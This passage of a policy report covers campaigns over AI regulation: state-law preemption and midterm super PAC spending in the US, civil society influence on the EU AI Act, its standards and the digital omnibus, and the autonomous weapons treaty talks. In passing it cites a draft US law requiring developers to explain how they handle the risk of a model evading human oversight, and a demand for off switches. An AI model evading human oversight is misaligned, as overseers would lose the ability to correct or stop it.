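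Critics also feared that the draft would reach further than its sponsors intended. For example, a state might require companies to test a chatbot for harm to children before releasing it. A company could call this a rule on development, since it would have to retrain the model if it failed the test, while the state would call it a rule on deployment. A court would have to decide, much as it would have had to interpret "disproportionate burden" a year earlier.

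By early December 2026 Congress had neither enacted a moratorium on state AI laws nor preempted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025. Each proposal after the first gave opponents part of what they wanted, which suggests that the coalition changed the terms on which Congress might override the states.

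### New alliances and their demands

Opponents of the moratorium didn't need to agree on what the law should be. After the vote, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, said in *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that it was easy for them to agree on what they didn't want, but that agreeing on what they wanted instead would be harder.

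Her institute helped organise an early attempt, the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement with almost no budget. More than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups signed it in July 2025, the day before Trump released his own AI Action Plan. They asked for AI policy that served public well-being, shared prosperity and a sustainable future, and accused technology and oil companies of writing the rules. Such general demands are hard to trace into any law. Trump's plan instead proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" regulations.

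The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was more specific, and political figures from left and right signed it alongside the unions and evangelical leaders. Its coordinator, the Future of Life Institute, has had a large endowment since a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported building it. They also asked for off switches on powerful systems and for safety tests on chatbots before children use them.

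No American legislature seems to have adopted the ban. The Great American AI Act draft would make large developers explain how they handle the risk of a model evading human oversight, a much weaker version of the off switch. California's SB 53 had a similar requirement six months before the declaration, so the declaration can't have been its source. SB 243's suicide protocol for companion chatbots was also in force before the declaration.

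The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group also formed in March 2026, is harder to classify. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, seems to list it as an ally of Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign network, which wants one federal law to override state laws. If so, the closest match to its demands is the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft, and credit for that would go mostly to the industry's side. But an alliance doesn't mean that AI companies fund the group, and its own influence on the draft's text is unclear.

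### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, technology companies and their backers, including Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the 99–1 vote by pledging up to $200 million to new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the aim was to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. One of the super PACs, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

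Groups that want tighter AI rules outspent the industry's network on federal races. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, 2026, with $44.4 million from those groups and $27.9 million from the industry's network. Some of the $44.4 million can't count as civil society money, because Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, one of the groups calling for safeguards. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, trace much of the spending to divisions within the AI industry.

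Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost, including the industry's biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

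Those results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats won both chambers by wide margins and would have beaten many of the same candidates anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but voters could call several issues major, and the question combined AI with the construction of data centres. The clearest result of the election was on that construction, with voters siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Those measures let people vote on the question directly, so the party of the candidates mattered less.

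Hashim expects the Democratic victory to make strong AI legislation much more likely. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms but that a federal standard could follow. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a new law would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Trump wants preemption, so the groups that defeated the moratorium may have to decide which state laws they would give up for federal rules, and musicians, parents and unions won't all agree.

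## How far did rights groups shape the EU AI Act and its standards?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies in all 27 member states and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, leaves most software alone, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, coordinated a coalition that spent three years trying to toughen the Act. Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum and AlgorithmWatch took part, and more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement in November 2021.

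The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position, then settle their differences in closed talks called trilogues. Three of the coalition's main demands fared as follows.

| Demand | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public places | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with three narrower exceptions |
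| Make users of high-risk AI assess its effects on fundamental rights | No such duty | Duty on nearly all users, with consultation of affected groups | Duty mainly on public bodies and providers of public services |
| Protect migrants from profiling and surveillance | Some border systems high-risk, existing EU databases exempt | Emotion recognition banned at borders, more systems high-risk | Emotion recognition allowed at borders, databases exempt until the end of 2030 |

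### From demand to law

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Commission's proposal would have let police scan a railway station for a man wanted for human trafficking, if a judge or an independent authority approved, because trafficking was on a list of 32 serious offences. Parliament would have forbidden the live scan but let police search recorded footage with a judge's permission. Under the final law, police can scan the station if their country has passed a law allowing it, a judge or independent authority agrees, and they have assessed the effects on fundamental rights. They can't scan for a fraudster, because the final list has only 16 offences and doesn't include fraud.

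The coalition therefore got somewhat tighter exceptions than the Commission had proposed, but no full ban. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a scorecard the coalition wrote jointly, argues that the Act opens the way to legalising some live uses for the first time in the EU. That fairly describes the Act's effect on governments that want the technology, but police may not use it at all in a country that passes no law to allow it. The Commission's first draft already contained that rule, so the coalition can't take credit for it.

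Searches of recorded footage are much less restricted than live ones. The coalition complained that mere suspicion of a crime might be enough to justify a search. The distinction became important in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, which would soon include Budapest's Pride march. Because police sent images to a state institute for matching, the government could say that the system wasn't live. Rights groups replied that the matching could be fast enough to count as live.

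The coalition's influence is easiest to see in the fundamental rights impact assessment. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the governments' position of December 2022 contained one. The coalition asked for it in its 2021 statement, and Parliament later added it to the text and kept it there. Amnesty International and its partners say that they "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for it, and the sequence of drafts supports their claim. However, more than 100 academics also signed an appeal for it in 2023, and the Dutch government already had a similar tool.

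Under the EU AI Act, a city that wants to use software to rank applicants for social housing would have to do an assessment describing how it will use the software, who is affected, what harm they risk, who supervises it and what happens if the harm occurs. Parliament's version would also have required the city to involve the people affected, and to give up the software if it had no plan for limiting the harm, but the final law drops both requirements. The city can note that the software may disadvantage single parents, describe its complaints procedure and start using it. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to do the assessment, which leaves out many of the people that unions represent.

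The coalition got least on migration. It wanted bans on profiling individual migrants and on forecasting migration in order to prevent it. Parliament accepted neither ban but classified forecasting tools as high-risk, and governments then removed that classification. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but not at borders, and it lets border authorities register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The Act clearly improves on the Commission's 2021 proposal in its treatment of the EU's large migration databases. The proposal would have exempted existing databases indefinitely unless they were significantly changed, but they now have to comply by the end of 2030.

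Smaller demands did better when no ministry or industry had much reason to resist. High-risk systems must be accessible to people with disabilities, as the European Disability Forum had asked. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, whereas the first draft put that duty only on the companies that supply them. Parliament also added a ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, which remained unchanged through the trilogues.

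### Why the gains shrank

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, but the majority for a complete ban on live facial recognition was smaller. The European People's Party, the largest group, had tried to restore the police exceptions and lost. The coalition could win that vote by lobbying members of Parliament, but it had much less effect on 27 national interior ministries, which had their own plans for the technology and no electoral reason to give them up.

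Parliament and the governments both had to agree, but the governments could walk away more easily. Without a deal, Parliament would have had no bans and no impact assessments, and the elections of June 2024 were approaching. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy had also begun to resist binding rules for the most powerful AI models, so members of Parliament had to defend those rules in the same talks. After three days of negotiation in December, governments accepted duties for the developers of such models, and Parliament accepted the exceptions for police. Trilogues have no public record, so outsiders can't tell exactly what was traded for what.

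The governments' most far-reaching success was the exemption for national security. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. An interior ministry could therefore scan a square for terrorists under a national security mandate without the judge's approval, impact assessment or register entry that the Act would otherwise require. If police used the same system to look for robbers, the Act would apply to that use. The ministry itself initially decides whether a use counts as national security, and Amnesty International points out that the Act sets no clear procedure for checking that decision.

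The Commission's proposal had exempted only military systems. Governments added national security in 2022, and minutes of ambassadors' meetings, reported in 2025 by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, suggest that France pressed hardest for it. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, which gave them a legal argument. The coalition answered that the EU's Court of Justice doesn't let governments escape EU law just by invoking national security, so they must justify exceptions case by case. Data protection law has a similar gap and still covers most policing, so the exemption is narrower than "a largely digital rights-free zone", as the scorecard calls it. How wide it is in practice will depend on whether such cases reach the courts.

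### What researchers have measured

Research on the Act has documented groups' preferences more than their influence. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) compared the preferences of companies, civil society groups and others, using responses to the Commission's public consultations, the largest of which drew about 1,200 in 2020. Every type of respondent was worried about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. That fits the resistance from France and Germany, but the study can't show influence because it covers only what respondents asked for before the law existed.

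Business had about two thirds of the meetings that members of Parliament held on the Act in 2023, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Yet the text Parliament adopted that June was much closer to the coalition's demands than the Commission's text was. Access to members is therefore a poor guide to the outcome on policing, though it may be a better guide to the rules that affect companies' costs. The scorecard blames "heavy industry lobbying" for a filter that lets suppliers decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area isn't high-risk. Parliament's own 2023 text already had a version of that filter.

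Fenner found a split between digital rights groups and groups worried about existential risk, but she based this on the arguments of just two very active organisations. Her study therefore describes the disagreement and doesn't measure how much either side achieved. She expected one conception of risk would probably win, because civil society has little room to influence EU policy.

Digital rights groups and groups like the Future of Life Institute both got some of what they wanted in the 2024 Act. It requires impact assessments, and it also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test for "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The 2021 proposal had no such rules for these models. The Future of Life Institute and similar groups had lobbied for them, but the release of ChatGPT in 2022 probably did more to put them into the law. The model rules have applied since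 August 2025, while most of the safeguards that the digital rights groups fought for haven't started to apply.

Nobody seems to have scored the coalition's demands against each draft the way Schneider and Baltz did for other Commission proposals. Palmiotto's version-by-version tracing comes closest. In the three cases here, both methods would lead to much the same conclusion, that the coalition had a large influence on Parliament's position, a modest influence on the law, and almost none where police and border authorities were directly concerned.

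### The committee that writes the standards

The Act says that the risk remaining in a high-risk system must be "acceptable". It doesn't say how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable or how a company should test for it. European standards are meant to answer such questions, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a body called Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). A standard passes through five steps:

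1. The Commission formally requests it. It did so for AI in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text by consensus.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone can comment.
4. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on it after consulting their own committees of local members.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from the presumption that they comply.

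European Commission officials attend meetings to explain the law but don't draft the text. EU law guarantees four organisations, including the consumer body ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a place in the process. They can join working groups, propose wording and comment on drafts, but they have no vote at the fourth step. Experts from other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

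CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Employer or interest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
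| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission disagrees, citing a survey launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts may be closer than they seem, because the survey's combined category includes independents, some of whom may be consultants. Either sample could also be skewed, because people who promote their work on LinkedIn may differ from those who answer a questionnaire about diversity. Neither sample covers the whole committee, which has more than 300 experts according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Even on the Commission's figures, civil society alone could be a small minority.

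Influence over the standards depends less on the number of members than on votes and the capacity to keep participating. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and so influence several votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society made up 4 percent of the French national committee and 2 of the 89 members of the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made the same point and turned out to have the same manager. In interviews by other researchers, experts from large companies described working in teams, while those from universities and civil society were often frustrated by the process.

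EU grants cover part of the funding gap. The Commission pays ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million for their work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys and lifts. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* lists an AI task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, paid for by a foundation-backed fund.

### What comment without a vote achieved

The most important dispute was over the meaning of "risk". International standards, which JTC 21 was expected to reuse where it could, define risk from the organisation's point of view. Under that definition, the maker of a hiring tool could have balanced the danger of discriminating against women with its own commercial opportunities. JTC 21 didn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard built on this definition, as the way to comply with the Act. The Commission had judged it unsuitable for that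 purpose, and the Commission's opinion matters because it can refuse to publish the resulting standards. Civil society experts say they improved the drafts, and they may have helped in this dispute, but the Commission's judgement is the better documented reason for JTC 21's decision.

ETUC also worked on the drafts for risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Together with a small business association, it proposed the inclusiveness group, which it has led since January 2023. The group publishes a newsletter on the committee's work. These are gains in access, but outsiders can't yet trace a particular clause to a union or consumer group because drafts aren't public until the enquiry. The Commission said in February 2026 that it hadn't yet approved any standard for the Act.

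The drafting ran so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025. They can now publish a draft without the final vote if it gets a positive result in the public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments made during the enquiry will then wait for the next version. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) adds that small groups of already active experts would finish some of the drafts. The change is a minor inconvenience for a company with a vote in several countries, but ANEC and ETUC can only comment, and a standard can now take effect before anyone addresses their comments. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

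Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes. The Commission replied that applying the rules for its own advisory groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the AI developers whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why their names should be secret. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration but made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could press for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

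### The digital omnibus

The late standards also gave opponents of the Act their best argument for delay, since companies said they couldn't prepare for rules whose details didn't exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut companies' compliance costs. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month.

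| Provision | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Impact assessments | Required | Required, but can reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| Systems that suppliers exempt from the high-risk rules | Public entry in the EU database | Entry with fewer details |
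| AI in machinery | Under the Act's high-risk rules | Mainly under separate machinery law |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to support it |

The delay also gives companies a reason to release AI systems early. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine groups, points out that a system already on the market before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless its maker substantially changes it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, could avoid those duties by releasing it before then. Public authorities that use such older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

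The coalition failed to get Parliament to reject the whole package, but it helped stop the Commission's plan to abolish public registration for systems that suppliers themselves declare exempt. Without registration, regulators might not have known which companies to ask for documents. EDRi says that civil society "pushed hard against this, together with many partners", and the EU's data protection authorities had also objected. But suppliers no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where they sell the system, details a campaigner would need to challenge them. Impact assessments also survived industry pressure, although a housing office might now copy its data protection paperwork and leave out harms unrelated to personal data.

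Governments and industry had more success with machinery. An AI system in a factory robot that sets the pace of work will now fall mostly under rules written for physical safety, which aren't designed to deal with surveillance or discrimination. EDRi attributes this change to intense lobbying, with support from the German government. Works councils may be able to fill part of the gap in protection, but only in countries that give them the power.

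The omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi supported the aim but objected to the drafting, which it thought could also cover lawful adult content and general-purpose tools that others had misused.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, does not think the omnibus weakened the Act. She considers the original rules for high-risk systems excessive and the amendments mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time. She and EDRi want opposite things, but their readings are partly compatible, because most of the duties remain in the law and governments have another year or more to reopen them. The omnibus left the facial recognition rules, which have applied since February 2025, unchanged.

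The half of the omnibus that concerns personal data is still under negotiation. In October 2026 governments agreed a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to netzpolitik.org's collected coverage, *Digitaler Omnibus*. A European Trade Union Institute study published in November concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, which Uber drivers have used to find out how the company treats them.

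## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons achieved?

Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed governments since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, making it one of the longest-running campaigns about AI. An example of such a weapon is a drone that a soldier launches over a wood and that then searches for anything resembling a tank and dives on it, without a pilot steering it. The EU's AI Act has no bearing on the campaign because it exempts military systems.

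### How the subject reached Geneva

A few non-governmental organisations agreed to form the coalition in New York in October 2012. Several founders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the founding organisations, published *Losing Humanity*, which argued for banning fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The campaign went public in London in April 2013. About five years later it had 76 member organisations in 32 countries, including Amnesty International, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. It now has more than 250.

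The British roboticist Noel Sharkey had been warning about armed robots since 2007, before the campaign began. In 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which governments mostly ignored. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines this delay and argues that the seriousness of a global problem does little to explain whether it gets a campaign. A few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch, act as gatekeepers, and smaller groups and donors tend to follow them. Gatekeepers consider whether an issue suits their mandate, who already works on it and whether a campaign could win. The history of this campaign fits her account, since by 2012 a different organisation was making much the same arguments that experts had made in 2009. American drone strikes were also in the news by then, which probably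 made the subject easier to take up.

Governments responded within months. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, recommended that countries suspend work on such weapons until they agreed on a framework. That November the members of the CCW, the UN treaty body on conventional weapons, decided to hold a meeting of experts. At that meeting, in May 2014, Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had worked with the Pentagon (The Verge's *UN to debate killer robots*). Arkin thinks robots, which feel neither fear nor anger, might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In 2016, after two more such meetings, CCW members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

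The campaign first called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It now favours a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest.

### One objection is enough

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework to which members add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The five existing protocols cover subjects such as blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Regulating autonomous weapons under the CCW would require a sixth.

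CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a text. The rule also covers procedure, so a state that dislikes a debate can refuse to adopt the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". CCW members adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

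The consensus rule also appeals to campaigners. Military powers stay in the talks because they know they can't be outvoted, and a protocol that Russia and the United States accepted would bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. The precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that CCW members agreed to it in 1995, before armies had widely used the lasers. But no major army depended on blinding lasers, and several now want autonomous drones.

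### Counting supporters

The campaign's most visible gain is the number of governments that say they want binding rules. Counts of these governments measure different things, so together they don't show a steady increase.

| Date | What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A ban | 5 |
| August 2020 | A ban | 30 |
| September 2025 | Negotiating within the CCW on the basis of its draft text | 42 |
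| September 2026 | Moving to negotiations | 76 |
| October 2026 | A new treaty of some kind | 130 |
| November 2026 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | 98 |

Campaign groups made all of these counts. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports the 42, which comes from a joint statement that anyone can check. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports the 76 and notes that 70 are CCW members. The 130 comes from a monitoring project linked to the campaign, and the 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots issued halfway through the November conference. The 42 and the 76 are the better guide to which governments would act, because a government that is "open to" negotiating may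 do nothing to start negotiations.

UN General Assembly votes are easier to compare. In the General Assembly a majority decides, so no state has a veto, but the resolutions aren't binding. These are the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
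| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | A finished CCW draft, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions' requests have become stronger. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. In 2026 Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted no, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). None of the resolutions started treaty talks. The campaign told CCW members in 2024 that opponents had kept a negotiating mandate out of that year's resolution (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). It also suspects that governments gave the CCW's experts a three-year mandate in 2023 partly to keep the subject away from the General Assembly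 (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*).

National policy has changed less. The Pentagon issued a directive in November 2012 requiring that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, but officials had worked on it for more than a year, so the report can't have prompted it. Belgium's parliament backed a ban in a 2018 resolution. No country seems to have passed a law forbidding its own forces to use autonomous weapons.

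### What the campaign can take credit for

The campaign has a strong claim to having put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda. The CCW's members had never discussed them before 2013, and took them up seven months after the campaign launched. Heyns's report also helped, as did France, which chaired the CCW that year and proposed the discussion.

The campaign also has a good claim to credit for an idea in the official texts. Article 36, a small British group in the coalition, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats were using it at the first CCW meeting a year later. By September 2025 the experts' draft included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a compromise between the Pentagon directive's word, "judgment", and the campaigners' word, "control".

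The rising number of supportive states is harder to attribute to the campaign. Austria leads on the General Assembly resolutions. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called in October 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and smaller governments may follow their lead. Six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders, co-sponsored a New York forum in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The institute was also a co-sponsor. The campaign probably made it easier for all of them to act by supplying arguments, drafting suggestions and a public tally that shows hesitant diplomats which states have already committed.

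Public opinion has mattered less than campaigners hoped, since few voters choose a party for its position on a weapons protocol. A survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2026 found that 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. An advocate paid for that survey, but Ipsos had earlier found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. Britain's government still didn't back a call for negotiations by Ireland and some 50 other states that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian.

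### Fifteen hours in September

The Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. By December 2025 its members had provisionally agreed on much of the wording. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

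The group adopted its final text on September 5, 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had cut provisions from it. The Washington Post reconstructed the last session from documents and the accounts of three people familiar with it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Post's September 26 report, says the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the changes took about 15 hours. Provisions that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed, along with one on ethical considerations. The session was closed to cameras and campaigners. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations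 couldn't keep up with the edits.

Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In one day, two governments removed one of the most concrete applications of human control, a principle campaigners had spent a decade getting into the draft. Even with the safeguards, the text would not have been binding, but negotiators would have started from it.

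### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, was the campaign's best chance for treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version with 30 days over two years. The campaign wanted the one-year deadline. In October it urged states to reject any mandate that set a lesser goal than a protocol or left the goal open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

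The week before the talks opened, Russia refused to adopt the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia raised the dispute again on the opening day (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico reporting that the other delegations got around the block by meeting informally, which kept out the EU and the other observers. The informal meetings also excluded the campaign.

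The fullest account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it shrank:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
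| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | All the operative parts stood in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Treaty supporters made the concessions |
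| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The conference adopted it |

Russia objected to particular words, while the United States opposed the direction of the text. On the first day, the United States had proposed five more years of discussion, limited to voluntary guidelines (NPR's *Killer robots* (2026)). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol, although both had joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions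 in the last hours because they feared the talks would produce nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said.

According to Jurist, the Group of Governmental Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any member can block the text, both within the group and when it comes up for adoption. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but it is a small step from the group's earlier task. The old mandate was to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The new one is to write the instrument itself, though states have not agreed what it must contain.

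The campaign lamented a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). By the test it had set in October, its allies should have rejected the deal. That would have ended the CCW process, at least for a time, and left the seven proposing states free to start again elsewhere. Instead, for two more years, any other forum will look like a rival to talks already under way.

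### The American and Russian case

Russia and the United States argue that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm, and to spare anyone who surrenders, whatever weapon they use. If an autonomous drone can't meet these requirements, using it is already illegal. Russia also says that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. The United States would let each country set its own controls in line with existing law, the Guardian reported.

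Suppose a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands in front of a drone that its operator launched half an hour earlier. The law forbids killing him. If the drone kills him, the operator can say she didn't see him, her commander can say the drone had passed its tests, and the manufacturer can say it wasn't there. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, insists that the commander remains responsible, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Campaigners reply that this responsibility means little without an agreed minimum of control, such as a time limit, a defined area or a way to call the drone back. The existing rules don't set one, and each army tests its own weapons, usually in secret.

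So the two sides could agree on what the law requires and still disagree about a treaty, because they mostly dispute who checks compliance. The American position would be stronger if national controls were stable, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, and the department hadn't published the new version by late September, according to the Post.

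States also have a military reason to resist limits on these weapons. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful. Neither side in a war wants to be the first to give up that advantage.

### Weapons already in use

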